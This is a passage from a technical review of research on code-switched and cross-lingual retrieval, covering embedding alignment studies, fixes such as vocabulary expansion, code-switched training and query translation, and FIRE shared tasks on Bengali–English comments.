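*Neither Here Nor There* (Mazumder, Pathak and colleagues, 2026), a separate study from the same group's work on factual questions, makes the most detailed comparison. The researchers collected 21,139 sentences, each in English, Hindi in Devanagari script, and a Hindi–English mixture in Latin letters. Two of the three source datasets had no Hindi version, so the researchers created one with Google Translate, apparently from the English. At least three fifths of the Hindi sentences are therefore machine translations.

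In one test, a model picks the translation of a sentence from eleven candidates of similar length. Guessing would be right 9% of the time. The general models are mBERT (multilingual BERT) and XLM-R. The "Hing" models are versions of these with further training on Hindi–English text, and those marked "Mixed" were trained on it in both scripts. The table averages the two directions for each pair, using vectors from the last layer. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts missing words in the mixed text, so a lower number means the text is more familiar to the model.

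| Model | English–Hindi | English–mixed | Hindi–mixed | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 54.3 | 48.8 | 32.7 | 462 |
| Hing-mBERT | 32.9 | 62.3 | 26.8 | 11 |
| Hing-mBERT-Mixed | 51.3 | 64.4 | 49.2 | 10 |
| XLM-R | 56.6 | 50.6 | 39.4 | 53 |
| Hing-RoBERTa | 21.3 | 68.5 | 20.3 | 16 |
| Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed | 84.1 | 89.7 | 75.3 | 16 |

In the two general models, the English and Hindi vectors are closest to each other, and the mixed-text vectors are closer to the English ones than to the Hindi ones. Mazumder and colleagues conclude that mixed text is only weakly connected to either language.

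The way the researchers built the corpus could produce the same order. Most of the Hindi is translated from the English, which is translated from the mixed sentence, and each translation can lose some meaning. The researchers got similar results with a second translation system, but the Hindi still went through the extra step. The mixed text also shares its alphabet and many of its words with the English version, while the Hindi version uses a different alphabet.

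The order is much less clear outside the last layer. Averaged over all layers, XLM-R scores 68.4 for English–Hindi, 68.1 for English–mixed and 66.6 for Hindi–mixed. Scores for a single direction can also mislead, because the test uses dot products without scaling the vectors to length one, so a candidate with a long vector can be the top match for many different queries. In the last layer, mBERT finds the Hindi translation of an English sentence 75% of the time, but the English translation of a Hindi sentence only 34% of the time.

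Familiarity with mixed text, the first candidate cause, isn't enough to give the versions of a sentence similar vectors. Hing-RoBERTa and Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed have about the same perplexity on the mixed text, yet the second is 55 points better at matching it with Hindi. Being able to process both scripts seems to matter more.

Mazumder and colleagues also report that training on mixed text brings its vectors closer to those of English but pushes English and Hindi vectors apart. This trade-off appears in Hing-mBERT and Hing-RoBERTa, which process only Latin letters. It isn't inevitable, because Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed improves on XLM-R for all three pairings of English, Hindi and mixed text.

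### A similarity measure that ignores the offset

The researchers also compared whole sets of vectors with centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let X contain the vectors of all the English sentences, one per row, and Y the vectors of their translations in the same order. After subtracting the average vector from each set,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. CKA is 1 if the sentences have the same arrangement in both sets, apart from rotation and scale. With only one number per sentence, it is the squared correlation. If three English sentences are at 1, 2 and 3 and their Hindi translations are at 11, 12 and 13, CKA is 1, although every Hindi sentence is far from its English version. If the mixed versions are at 1, 3 and 2, CKA is only 0.25, although they are much nearer.

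Subtracting the averages removes any offset shared by every sentence in a language, so CKA is a useful test of the offset account, though Mazumder and colleagues don't use it that way. If a constant offset were the only difference between two languages, their CKA would be 1. In mBERT, it peaks at about 0.56 for English and Hindi, and for mixed text it is about 0.52 with English and 0.33 with Hindi. The versions must therefore also differ in how the sentences are arranged, whether because of the model or translation errors.

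Further training on mixed text raises the English–mixed value to about 0.78 in the middle layers of Hing-mBERT. An offset can't explain that change either.

Two other analyses suggest that models read mixed text mainly through English. In one, researchers rank the tokens of each mixed sentence by their influence on its vector, and English tokens rank higher on average. But the English words in Hindi–English text are often nouns, while the Hindi words include many particles and verb endings, and content words may rank higher in any language. The method also measures each token's effect on the vector's length, which cosine similarity ignores.

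The other analysis predicts the mixed sentence's vector from the vectors of its English and Hindi versions. The English vector predicts it better than the Hindi one, and the two together predict it best. The researchers take this as a sign that Hindi adds information of its own. However, a regression fitted and measured on the same sentences nearly always improves with more predictors, so the gain from adding Hindi would need to be checked on new sentences.

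### Same meaning or same topic

In most of these tests the wrong candidates are random sentences, so a model could find the right one by recognising its topic. *Examining Multilingual Embedding Models Cross-Lingually Through LLM-Generated Adversarial Examples* (Michail, Clematide and Sennrich, 2025) makes this harder by using distractors with similar wording but a different meaning. The test sentences are German and French news sentences with their translations, and GPT-4 wrote four distractors for each. One sentence says that Germany's Left Party adopts its programme for the European elections in Bonn. In one distractor the party rejects the programme, and in another the programme is for the national elections.

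A model has to place the true translation closer to the original than any of the four distractors. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. The researchers also ran the test after machine-translating both sides into English.

| Model | German–French directly | Both sides in English |
|---|---|---|
| LaBSE | 94.4 | 91.8 |
| Multilingual MPNet | 91.6 | 88.7 |
| Multilingual E5-large | 91.2 | 91.2 |
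| gte-multilingual-base | 90.5 | 90.5 |
| Multilingual E5-base | 87.1 | 90.8 |

A model that recognised only topics could not reach 87%, so closeness between vectors largely reflects meaning. Most of the remaining errors don't seem to come from working across languages, since 8 to 11% of answers are still wrong after everything is translated into English. Translation causes some of those errors by replacing specific terms with broader ones, and it clearly helps only E5-base.

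Flaws in the test may also cause some of the errors. The researchers checked 200 distractors in each language and found that over 98% met their criteria. If 2% of distractors were faulty, about 8% of the questions would contain at least one.

LaBSE learned from translation pairs and does best, as we would expect if training pairs are the main cause. But E5-large beats E5-base by four points after the same kind of training, so model size also matters.

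Michail and colleagues measured how much similarity to the original sentence fell when a distractor differed from it by only one word. They divided the fall by the usual similarity gap between translations and unrelated sentences, so that models with different spreads could be compared. (The centre distances in CSR-L would need a similar correction.) Changing a name lowered similarity more than changing any other type of word, in both languages and all five models. Replacing "adopts" with "refuses" reverses what a sentence says, but changing a name often means the sentence is about a different news story. The vectors may therefore still give extra weight to what a sentence is about.

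All five candidates in this test are in the same language, so a constant language offset would barely affect the results. E5-large can choose correctly 91% of the time here and still rank an irrelevant English passage above the right Arabic one.

### When similarity doesn't predict the choice of document

If language offsets make texts in the same language look more alike, they might also affect which document a language model uses for its answer. Ki, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Where's Waldo?* by giving eight language models two Wikipedia articles on the same subject, one in English and one in French, Chinese, Japanese, Korean or Bengali. The models always received both articles, so no search was involved.

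In one condition, the researchers changed a fact in the English article. The French article might say that Kane Tanaka was the third-oldest verified person ever, and the English one that she was the fourth-oldest. On average, models gave the non-English article's answer 55.7 percentage points more often when the question was in that article's language than when it was in English. When the English article lacked the fact, the five commercial models did about equally well in both languages.

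Ki and colleagues used the vectors of three open models to calculate how much closer each question was to the article in its own language than to the article in the other language. They correlated this advantage with whether the model cited the article in the question's language. Only five of the 30 correlations (three models, five language pairs and two question languages) were statistically significant. All five were positive, but the largest was 0.27, which corresponds to about 7% of the variation.

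The researchers reasonably conclude that similarity doesn't reliably predict the choice, but 24 of the 30 correlations are positive, and the average of all 30 is about 0.08. Judging by which results reached significance, most were probably based on roughly 100 questions, too few to distinguish a correlation below about 0.2 from chance.

A correlation across questions also can't detect a constant offset. If every French question were closer to the French article than to the English one by the same 0.2, similarity could explain why the model prefers French articles, and the correlation would still be zero. The test is good evidence that similarity doesn't explain why a model follows the French article on one question and the English article on the next, but it is much weaker evidence about the average preference.

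Ki and colleagues also looked for an effect of training on text that rarely mixes languages. Such an effect should make an answer more predictable when the question and article share a language. Answers were more predictable in that case in 25 of 30 comparisons, but only five of those differences were significant, and one comparison showed a significant difference in the opposite direction.

They came closer to a causal test by switching off attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, switching off the eight heads most associated with the preference reduced the difference from 63.0 to 56.3 points, while switching off eight random heads reduced it to 61.2. Those heads contribute to the preference, but most of it must arise elsewhere.

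### Closer vectors without better classification

In the Hindi–English study, Mazumder and colleagues trained each of their models to classify sentiment in English tweets and tested it on Hindi–English ones. The models that match English and mixed sentences better also tend to classify the mixed tweets better, with F1 rising from 0.42 for mBERT to 0.62 for Hing-RoBERTa-Mixed. This correlation does not by itself show that bringing the vectors closer together improves classification.

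The researchers tried exactly that. Before the sentiment training, they trained mBERT further on four fifths of their three-version sentences. One variant had an extra term in its loss that pulls the versions of each sentence together:

L_align = average of (1 − cosine similarity) over English–Hindi, English–mixed and Hindi–mixed

| Model | English–mixed matching | F1 on mixed tweets |
|---|---|---|
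| mBERT | 48.8 | 0.420 |
| Further training without the extra term | 50.2 | 0.529 |
| Further training with the extra term | 66.5 | 0.533 |

Further training alone produced almost all of the improvement in F1, though it barely changed how well the vectors matched. Adding the extra term raised matching by 16 points but F1 by only 0.005. For this task, training on such text seems to have helped mBERT more than bringing the vectors closer together. The comparison doesn't fully separate the two effects, because even without the extra term the model was trained to predict whether pairs of sentences were translations. The later training on English tweets may also have moved the vectors again.

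Training could have helped in several ways. When someone types Hindi in Latin letters among English words, the word fragments are rare, the alphabet is the same as English's, and the most informative words may be English. Comparing vectors can't separate these causes while they all change together. One of the source datasets also includes its mixed sentences with the Hindi words in Devanagari. Running the same tests on both versions would change only the script. If the mixed text were still closer to English than to Hindi, the shared alphabet could not be the main reason.

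## What happens when training or the search pipeline is changed

Changing one part of a system and retesting it gives better evidence about causes than comparing the vectors of finished models. If unfamiliar words cause most of the loss on mixed queries, giving a model those words should recover most of it. But a fix often changes several things at once, so a large gain doesn't always confirm the suspected cause.

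This formula makes some of the gains comparable:

share recovered = (score after the change − score before) / (reference score − score before)

In the invented currency example, the English query scored 60 and the mixed one 52. A change that raised the mixed query's score to 56 would recover half the loss. The reference is the English score from before the change, because otherwise a model could appear to close the gap by getting worse at English.

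### Adding words to an English model

An English embedding model splits many Chinese and Japanese words into fragments that it rarely met in training. Zeng and colleagues gave such words entries of their own in two English models, a method called lexicon-based vocabulary expansion. With German words for illustration, it works like this:

1. Take a bilingual dictionary with pairs such as "Währung" and "currency".
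2. Add the frequent foreign words that the model's vocabulary lacks.
3. Split each English translation of a new word into the model's existing tokens, and average their vectors.
4. If the word has several translations, average the results.
5. If it has none, start from random numbers.

In symbols, an English word s that splits into the tokens T(s), and a new word t with the translations N(t), have the vectors

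v(s) = (1/|T(s)|) Σ e(k), summed over the tokens k in T(s)

e(t) = (1/|N(t)|) Σ v(s), summed over the translations s in N(t)

"Währung" then enters the network with the vector for "currency", and the rest of the network is unchanged. "Schloss" means both "castle" and "lock", so it gets the average of two unrelated vectors.

The scores below are averages over the four CSR-L datasets.

| Model | Second language | English queries | Mixed, before | Mixed, after | Share recovered |
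|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| e5-large-v2 | Chinese | 47.22 | 35.32 | 43.50 | 69% |
| e5-large-v2 | Japanese | 47.22 | 34.70 | 39.80 | 41% |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | Chinese | 42.45 | 30.09 | 37.73 | 62% |
| all-MiniLM-L12-v2 | Japanese | 42.45 | 29.94 | 34.34 | 35% |

In Chinese, e5-large-v2 recovers 80% of its loss on Touché and 85% on TREC-COVID, but only 16% on HumanEval. Its average is 43.50, slightly above multilingual E5-large's 42.76. English queries never use the new entries, so English scores should stay the same.

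Zeng and colleagues emphasise the part of the gap that remains and conclude that code-switching is more than a vocabulary problem. The remaining gap could have other causes. The dictionary lacks some words and gives the wrong sense of others, and Japanese verb endings may make matches rarer than in Chinese. Some of the human rewriters also changed the meaning of queries, such as the one about mRNA vaccines, and adding vocabulary cannot correct that.

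The partial recovery from expansion has two possible explanations. Expansion replaces rare fragments with whole words, but it also supplies the English meanings of those words, which is close to translating the query word by word. Both models are also English-only. A multilingual model already has trained vectors for much of the Chinese vocabulary, so these results do little to explain why multilingual E5-large loses 6.9 points or Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B loses 4.7.

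### Training on artificially mixed text

Researchers first mixed languages artificially in training text to improve search across languages, not to handle mixed-language queries. In *Boosting Zero-shot Cross-lingual Retrieval by Training on Artificially Code-Switched Data*, Litschko, Artemova and Plank (2023) took English queries and passages for training a cross-encoder and replaced each word, with a probability of 0.5, with a dictionary translation. They used one language for the query and another for the passage, so if both contained "currency", one might end up with the German "Währung" and the other with the Italian "valuta".

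They measured MRR@10, which averages 1/rank of the first relevant result and counts 0 if the top ten contain none.

| Training data | Query and passages in the same language | In different languages |
|---|---|---|
| English | 25.5 | 15.7 |
| English with translated words | 25.8 | 20.8 |
| Full machine translations | 29.5 | 26.8 |

A dictionary provides almost half the cross-lingual benefit of full translation (5.1 of 11.1 points). Same-language scores stay about the same on average but fall in some versions of the method. For example, a model trained on many languages at once, with a dictionary made from Wikipedia titles, lost 3.4 points in Arabic.

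Litschko and colleagues argue that a ranker trained only on English learns to look for identical words, which fails when the languages differ. Their results support this. In collections with queries and passages in several languages, the score rose from 7.4 to 13.0 for queries that shared no tokens with the right passage, and barely changed for those that shared more than three. The average gain was similar for the six training languages (4.1 points) and all fourteen languages tested (3.9), so the ranker can't just have memorised dictionary entries.

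Training naively on code-switched text can align languages more closely but make a model worse at judging relevance, according to *Code Mixologist* (2026), a guide to building models for such text. ContrastiveMix, a 2024 method, uses one loss for aligning languages and another for judging relevance.

MiLQ has real mixed queries to test the idea on. Kim and colleagues trained a third late-interaction model, Mixed-Distill, which differs from Mono-Distill and Cross-Distill only in its training data. They made its training queries and passages by replacing words with translations from a bilingual dictionary, without machine translation.

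| Documents | Query | Mono-Distill | Mixed-Distill | Cross-Distill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | Native | 28.60 | 35.41 | 41.42 |
| English | Mixed | 45.89 | 50.55 | 51.44 |
| English | English | 57.93 | 56.60 | 51.48 |
| Chinese, Persian or Russian | Native | 47.92 | 48.20 | 48.44 |
| Chinese, Persian or Russian | Mixed | 44.94 | 47.51 | 46.30 |
| Chinese, Persian or Russian | English | 43.16 | 49.14 | 49.40 |

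For English documents, the gap between English and mixed queries is 12.0 points with Mono-Distill and practically zero with Cross-Distill. Less than half of that difference comes from better results on mixed queries, which gain 5.6 points, and the rest comes from English queries losing 6.5 points. Mixed-Distill halves the gap to 6.1 points, mostly through better results on mixed queries, which gain 4.7 points while English queries lose 1.3.

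The gain depends on how well the model already handled the language. Replacing Mono-Distill with Mixed-Distill raises scores on mixed queries by about ten points in Swahili and nine in Somali, but lowers them by 1.5 points in German.

On Chinese, Persian and Russian documents, Cross-Distill scored 2.1 points lower on mixed queries than on native ones, while Mixed-Distill scored 0.7 points lower. In this small test, much of the penalty may therefore come from a lack of training on mixed sentences rather than from mixing itself.

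Prompted language models improve less with this kind of training. Mohamed and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on about 14,600 examples from TED talk transcripts. In each example, the model received a passage in English and another language and had to write the version with foreign nouns. On English questions with Arabic nouns, accuracy rose by 0.04, a little over a third of the 0.11 it had fallen when the nouns were swapped in. The smallest gain, for French, was 0.03.

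The model wasn't trained on multiple-choice questions like those in the test, but its training examples used the same style of noun replacement as the test. People who mix languages also switch other kinds of words. Fine-tuning on the same talks without any switched nouns would show how much of the gain came from the mixing.

### Pulling translations together

Hong and colleagues designed their training for collections that contain two languages. They used GPT-4o to translate the passages paired with 2,800 English questions. The loss is L = L_JSD + L_NCE.

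The first term compares the vector of an English passage with that of its translation. It turns each vector z into a set of probabilities, one per dimension, and measures how much the two sets differ:

P(z)ᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

L_JSD = √[ ½ Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ) + ½ Σ Qᵢ log(Qᵢ/Mᵢ) + ε ]

P belongs to the English passage and Q to the translation, M is their average, and ε is a small constant. Apart from ε, the quantity under the root is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when P and Q are identical. For unit vectors with hundreds of dimensions, this loss is roughly proportional to the ordinary distance between the vectors. The second term is InfoNCE, which trains the model to match each translated passage with its English question rather than the other English questions in the batch.

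All the candidates in the InfoNCE term are in English, so a constant language offset would affect them equally and InfoNCE would not train the model to remove it. The first term would, because it penalises any distance between a passage and its translation. This may be why the two terms work best together. In tests with jina-embeddings-v3 and English questions, the average rescaled Max@R score, where 100 is perfect, rose from 66.6 to 71.4 with InfoNCE alone and to 76.5 with both terms.

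With the first term alone, it fell to 39.0. A model can satisfy that term by giving every text almost the same vector, which would explain the collapse. Another model, gte-multilingual-base, did not collapse in this way.

The next table shows how often a search of XQuAD's English and Chinese passages returned both versions of the right passage in the top ten for Chinese questions.

| Model | Before | After |
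|---|---|---|
| Multilingual E5-base | 0.5% | 55.9% |
| gte-multilingual-base | 58.8% | 63.1% |
| jina-embeddings-v3 | 58.6% | 70.7% |
| BGE-M3 | 63.2% | 68.5% |

E5-base could probably match Chinese with English before it was trained on the 2,800 examples, which seem too few to teach that ability. More likely, the training reduced the effect of language on the ranking. This fits the language-oracle experiment, in which most of the cross-lingual loss disappeared once all the documents were in one language.

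Training did little harm to same-language search. On XQuAD, jina-embeddings-v3 ranked the right passage first for 89.5% of Chinese questions after training, up from 88.2%, and for 86.4% of Thai ones, up from 82.4%. On Belebele, it lost about a point in Vietnamese and up to 0.8 points in English. These figures don't cover E5-base, which changed far more and could have lost more. The English score after training varies with the partner language, so Hong and colleagues apparently trained a separate model for each pair, and aligning two languages may be easier than aligning fourteen.

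Training that improves alignment between one pair of text types can worsen it for another. Mazumder and colleagues trained models further on sentences in English, Hindi and a mixture of the two, then evaluated them on a harder version of their matching test, with 100 wrong candidates. The training improved ordinary mBERT's accuracy on all three pairings. In Hing-mBERT, which had already specialised in mixed text, it raised English–Hindi accuracy from 20.8% to 52.5% but lowered English–mixed accuracy from 40.7% to 35.1%.

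### Using English as the common space

Jang, Hong and Lim (2026), in *MIMO*, aligned fourteen languages by having a smaller model copy the vectors of a large one. The large model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, reads only English. In the first stage, the small model reads a sentence in some other language and learns to reproduce the large model's vector for the English version, from up to 500,000 sentence pairs per language. The second stage combines this copying with contrastive training on queries and passages in different languages:

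L = λ · L_contrastive + (1 − λ) · L_copy, with λ = 0.2

The comparison models were trained on the same search data, but not to copy a large model. Scores are nDCG@20 averaged over six mixed-language collections and, for same-language search, nDCG@10 averaged over ten languages.

| Small model | Training | Mixed-language collections | Same-language search |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R large | Same-language pairs | 31.4 | 38.3 |
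| XLM-R large | Cross-language pairs | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| XLM-R large | MIMO | 60.7 | 44.2 |
| mmBERT base | Same-language pairs | 30.9 | 37.9 |
| mmBERT base | Cross-language pairs | 51.3 | 37.5 |
| mmBERT base | MIMO | 58.1 | 39.5 |

The first two rows for each model are the clearest evidence here that a lack of cross-language training pairs causes much of the problem, because those rows differ only in the pairing. The size of the effect depends on the test. Four of the six collections consist of translations, where a model must find every version of the right document to score well. On one of these, Belebele, cross-language pairs raise XLM-R's score by 38 points. On the two NeuCLIR collections, which have English queries and ordinary Chinese and Russian documents, they raise it by 10 and 6 points.

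MIMO's further gain of about seven points is harder to attribute. Without the first stage, XLM-R scores 52.8, no better than with cross-language pairs alone, so the gain depends on that stage. The first stage adds both a large, strong model to copy and millions of translated sentences. Training on the same sentences without the large model would help separate their effects.

Copying and contrastive training also affect the embedding space differently. Jang and colleagues measured the average squared distance between translations and how evenly all the texts spread through the space. Copying alone in the second stage brought translations closest together but left unrelated texts too close to tell apart easily. Contrastive training alone spread the texts more evenly but left translations farther apart. MIMO did not lower the average score in same-language search, but it did lower scores in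 some languages. With mmBERT, it scored 43.7 in Arabic and 31.8 in Hindi, against 50.3 and 36.2 for the model trained on same-language pairs. With XLM-R, it had no such losses.

*MILCO* (Nguyen, Lei and colleagues, 2025) replaces the usual vector with a list of weighted English words. For a Vietnamese question about Tesla's net worth, the model gives weight to "tesla", "worth", "net" and "price". A search engine can then match queries and documents by these words, much as BM25 does, whatever language they were written in. The model first trains on 594 million translation pairs, learning to reproduce the word weights that an English model gives to the English text in each pair. It then trains on search data.

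On MKQA, with questions in 25 languages and English documents, MILCO finds an answer in the top 100 results for 76.6% of questions, compared with 75.1% for BGE-M3's dense vectors and 39.9% for BM25. Without the first training stage, MILCO's average score on MIRACL, a same-language test in 18 languages, drops from 69.4 to 59.2, and the words it assigns to a text no longer clearly relate to that text.

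Some names are lost in this conversion. For a Chinese question about music from Momo, a Chinese streaming service, the English word list omitted the name, and a document about Apple Music outranked the one about Momo. Nguyen and colleagues fixed this by having the model also keep important words in the original language. That raised the MIRACL average from 69.4 to 72.3, and the Chinese score by almost five points. A model with ordinary vectors and the same search data scored 70.9, slightly better than MILCO with English words alone but worse than MILCO with the kept words. The kept words don't help match a Chinese question to an English document about Momo, because the two texts write the name differently.

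### Translating first

A search engine can also translate the query before searching. Kim and colleagues did this with machine translation, then searched English documents using BM25 or Mono-Distill.

| Languages | Query | BM25 | BM25 after translation | Mono-Distill | Mono-Distill after translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili, Somali | Native | 12.35 | 41.07 | 9.53 | 50.14 |
| Swahili, Somali | Mixed | 38.35 | 48.10 | 36.34 | 56.92 |
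| Finnish, German, French | Native | 8.56 | 46.01 | 41.32 | 56.25 |
| Finnish, German, French | Mixed | 34.92 | 47.08 | 52.26 | 56.78 |

Translated mixed queries come within about two points of the original English queries, which score 48.71 with BM25 and 57.93 with Mono-Distill. They also score higher than translated native queries, most clearly in Somali (57.69 against 49.28), presumably because some of their words are already in English and the translator has fewer to get wrong.

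This test favors translation because the Swahili and Somali queries were themselves translated from English, and the people who wrote the mixed queries could see the English version. A good translation back into English will therefore come close to the original wording. A query that someone first thought of in Somali might not have such an obvious English equivalent.

Translation quality also makes a big difference. When Litschko and colleagues translated test queries and passages into English word by word with a dictionary, cross-lingual scores rose by only 0.2 points and same-language scores fell by 4.2.

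Translating the query is less useful when the documents are in several languages. The engine then has to search each language separately and merge the results, or translate the documents instead. For English queries, *Distillation for Multilingual Information Retrieval* (Yang, Lawrie and Mayfield, 2024) compared document translation with training a multilingual late-interaction model. Scores are nDCG@20, which ranges from 0 to 1.

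| Method | CLEF 2003 (English, French, German, Spanish) | NeuCLIR 2022 (Chinese, Persian, Russian) | NeuCLIR 2023 (same languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents translated into English | 0.669 | 0.403 | 0.361 |
| Multilingual model trained on English | 0.699 | 0.393 | 0.357 |
| Multilingual model trained on translations | 0.675–0.699 | 0.444–0.474 | 0.388–0.404 |

Training on translated passages works better than translating the documents, and it takes less work for a large collection. The training passages need translating only once, whereas translating the documents means translating all ten million in NeuCLIR and every new one. On the European collection, training on English alone did just as well as training on translated passages, so translated training data seem worthwhile mainly for languages less like English.

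Document translation can also bring language bias back. Yang and colleagues warn that if one language is translated better than another, documents in the better-translated language may rank systematically higher.

The ranges in the last row cover three ways of mixing languages within a training batch, which produced mostly similar results. Batch composition mattered a great deal in the *LAReQA* experiments because a model could reject most wrong answers by their language. Here the model learns to reproduce another model's relevance scores, and the researchers assign languages at random, so knowing a passage's language doesn't help the model predict its score.

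### Gains on mixed queries and losses on English ones

Three of these repairs can be compared directly in MiLQ because they share the same queries, documents and starting model. The middle columns show the share of Mono-Distill's loss on mixed queries that each repair recovers, and the last column shows the change in points for English queries.

| Change | Swahili, Somali | Finnish, German, French | English queries |
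|---|---|---|---|
| Code-switched training | 44% | 25% | −1.3 |
| Cross-lingual training | 58% | 17% | −6.5 |
| Translating the query | 95% | 80% | 0 |

Translation recovers the most performance and leaves English queries unchanged, but it requires running a translation model on every query that isn't entirely in English. Mono-Distill can find these documents once the queries are translated, so the collection is not what makes the mixed queries hard. For a system that can't run a translation model, code-switched training looks like the better compromise if many users type in English, while cross-lingual training is better for people who search only in Swahili or Somali.

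The alignment methods don't fit in this table because they address the ranking of documents in different languages, and nobody tested them on mixed queries. The tests of vocabulary expansion and query translation used no mixed-language collections. Litschko and colleagues found that code-switched training helps in such collections, but they tested only single-language queries. An English translation of a mixed query could still rank irrelevant English documents above the right Arabic one, so a company with bilingual staff and a bilingual archive might need fixes for both mixed queries and ranking across languages. The balanced retriever, which takes equal numbers of results from each language, would be easy to try first.

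## Natural text, constructed tests and claims of reliability

Researchers, hired translators or language models wrote most of the mixed-language queries in these experiments. The text people type into search boxes and comment fields is often shorter, can cover other subjects, and in many languages has no standard spelling.

### Mixed queries in a search log

Gupta, Bali and colleagues (2014), in *Query Expansion for Mixed-Script Information Retrieval*, analysed a log of 13.78 billion Bing searches from India, which contained about 30 million distinct queries, almost all in the Roman alphabet. They used a classifier to label each word in a random 1% of the distinct queries as Hindi or English. They counted a query as transliterated if at least 40% of its words were Hindi, and about 6% of the distinct queries met that threshold.

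The 6% doesn't measure how often people switch languages. It includes queries entirely in romanised Hindi, and half of it consists of names and websites. The rule also leaves out three-word queries with one Hindi word.

Gupta and colleagues also report that these queries make up about 0.011% of all searches, but that figure and the 6% can't both be right. Six percent of 30 million different queries is 1.8 million, and each was typed at least once, but 0.011% of 13.78 billion searches is only 1.5 million. They may have divided the traffic of their 1% sample by the traffic of the whole log. The true share would then be about 1.1%, which is closer to their description of these queries as a sizeable part of search traffic.

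The log is more useful for showing what such queries look like. They average 2.86 words, and 27% are about films, songs and television, as in "ik din ayega lyrics". Constructed tests cover other topics, such as biomedicine and programming in CSR-L, and their queries are often longer. A three-word query gives a model little context for interpreting an unfamiliar word, so performance could drop more on real queries than in these tests.

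### One word with many spellings

Hindi has a standard spelling in Devanagari but none in Roman letters. Gupta and colleagues list nine ways to type the word for "first", including "pahala", "pehla", "pahila" and "pehlaa". One Roman spelling can also stand for several words. For example, "man" can be the English word, the Hindi word for "mind" or a spelling of the Hindi word for "reputation".

BM25 treats each spelling as a different word, and an embedding model may split the spellings into different fragments. Gupta and colleagues measured how much spelling variation reduced retrieval accuracy, using 25 searches for Hindi songs in a collection of 62,888 lyrics in Roman and Devanagari scripts. They trained a neural network to find other spellings of each query word. Adding the other Roman spellings to the query raised mean average precision (MAP) from 0.291 to 0.415, and adding the Devanagari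 spellings as well raised it to 0.504.

CSR-L and MiLQ don't cover this problem, because their writers used ordinary spelling. Some of the question-answering tests do include romanised text, but a language model that romanises thousands of sentences may spell each word the same way every time, which would be easier to handle than the varied spellings of thousands of people.

### Searching Bengali–English comments

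The Forum for Information Retrieval Evaluation (FIRE) runs competitions on text that people actually wrote. *Overview of the Mixed Script Information Retrieval (MSIR) at FIRE-2016* (Banerjee, Chakma and colleagues, 2017) describes the fourth year of one series, which included classifying Bengali–English questions. For a newer series, Chanda and Pal collected 50 posts from Facebook groups as queries and 107,900 comments as documents (*Overview of the shared task on code-mixed information retrieval*). About 49% of the words are Bengali and 42% are English. Each query has an average of 16 relevant comments.

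In 2024 all the Bengali was in Roman letters. For 2025, Chanda, Tewari and Pal kept Bengali words in Bengali script (*Findings of the Code-Mixed Information Retrieval from Social Media Data*), so the collection mixed scripts as well as languages. They gave the teams 20 queries for training and used the other 30 for testing. These are the best runs of some of the teams; P@5 is the share of the top five results that are relevant.

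| Year | Team | Method | MAP | P@5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | TextTitans | Prompting GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.704 | 0.79 |
| 2024 | Team BITS | Sentence-BERT and other methods | 0.233 | 0.43 |
| 2025 | MUCS | Three word-matching methods combined | 0.212 | 0.42 |
| 2025 | Defense_NLP | BM25, E5 and a cross-encoder combined | 0.187 | 0.39 |
| 2025 | CodeWeavers | BM25, then an embedding model | 0.156 | 0.28 |
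| 2025 | IRSolver | BM25, then ColBERT | 0.064 | 0.23 |
| 2025 | AiNauts | BM25, then Sentence-BERT | 0.054 | 0.17 |

The 2025 winner used no neural network. MUCS combined its three ranked lists with reciprocal rank fusion, which gives each document the score

RRF(d) = Σ 1 / (k + rank of d in the list), summed over the lists

With the usual k of 60, a comment ranked fifth on two lists scores 2/65, or 0.031, while one ranked first on one list and fortieth on the other scores 0.026. The method therefore favours comments that rank fairly high on both lists.

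This result doesn't establish that word matching is better for mixed text, because AiNauts used an English Sentence-BERT model and IRSolver used ColBERT without further training. How the teams prepared the text also mattered a great deal. MUCS switched off the usual removal of word endings and common words, which can damage romanised Bengali. AiNauts reports an 83% improvement over BM25, which implies that its own BM25 scored only about 0.03.

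Neither overview explains why the best score fell from 0.70 to 0.21. The second script is an obvious possible cause, but the 2025 teams also used different methods, and none of them prompted a large language model to judge relevance. The 2024 winner may also have benefited from the order of the documents, which its method used alongside GPT-3.5's judgements. If the file kept the comments under each post together, relevant comments would often be adjacent, and a system could exploit this without understanding any Bengali.

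In *CoLIR*, which describes the IRSolver entry, Shroff notes that Bengali আছে ("there is") is spelled both "aache" and "a6e", where the 6 stands for the first sound of the Bengali word for six. Adding similar-sounding words to the training queries raised BM25's MAP from 0.176 to 0.213. Shroff expanded only names and words labelled as English, so spelling is also inconsistent outside the Bengali part of the text.

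In one of Shroff's test queries, someone asks where to get a rapid antigen test in Hyderabad, using the phrase "keu janate parben" ("can anyone tell me"). The fourth result also contains "janate parben", but it is a request for a good website for finding PDFs. Such phrases are common in real requests for help, but someone rewriting an English query for a benchmark may never add one.

### How researchers make mixed text

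FIRE's queries are realistic, but they have no all-English or all-Bengali versions, so it's impossible to tell from a MAP of 0.21 how much mixing the languages lowers performance. Constructed tests have such versions, but each way of making them introduces its own errors.

| Source of the mixed text | Examples | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collected from users | FIRE, LinCE SA | Real switches and spellings | Usually no single-language version |
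| Rewritten by bilingual people | CSR-L, MiLQ | Same documents and relevance judgements | Few queries, and the habits of a few writers |
| Word substitution | Training data of Litschko and colleagues | Exact control over the amount of mixing | Wrong senses and missing word endings |
| Generated by a language model | CS-MTEB, CodeMixBench | Thousands of examples in many languages | The model's own habits and unnoticed changes in meaning |

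Researchers could also start with real mixed sentences and translate them into one language. The Hindi–English sentences in PHINC already have human English translations. If annotators labelled the sentiment of both versions, researchers could compare a classifier's scores on the two. Translation errors would lower the English score and make the gap look too small, whereas in most constructed tests they lower the mixed score and make the gap look too large.

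### Natural switches and altered ones

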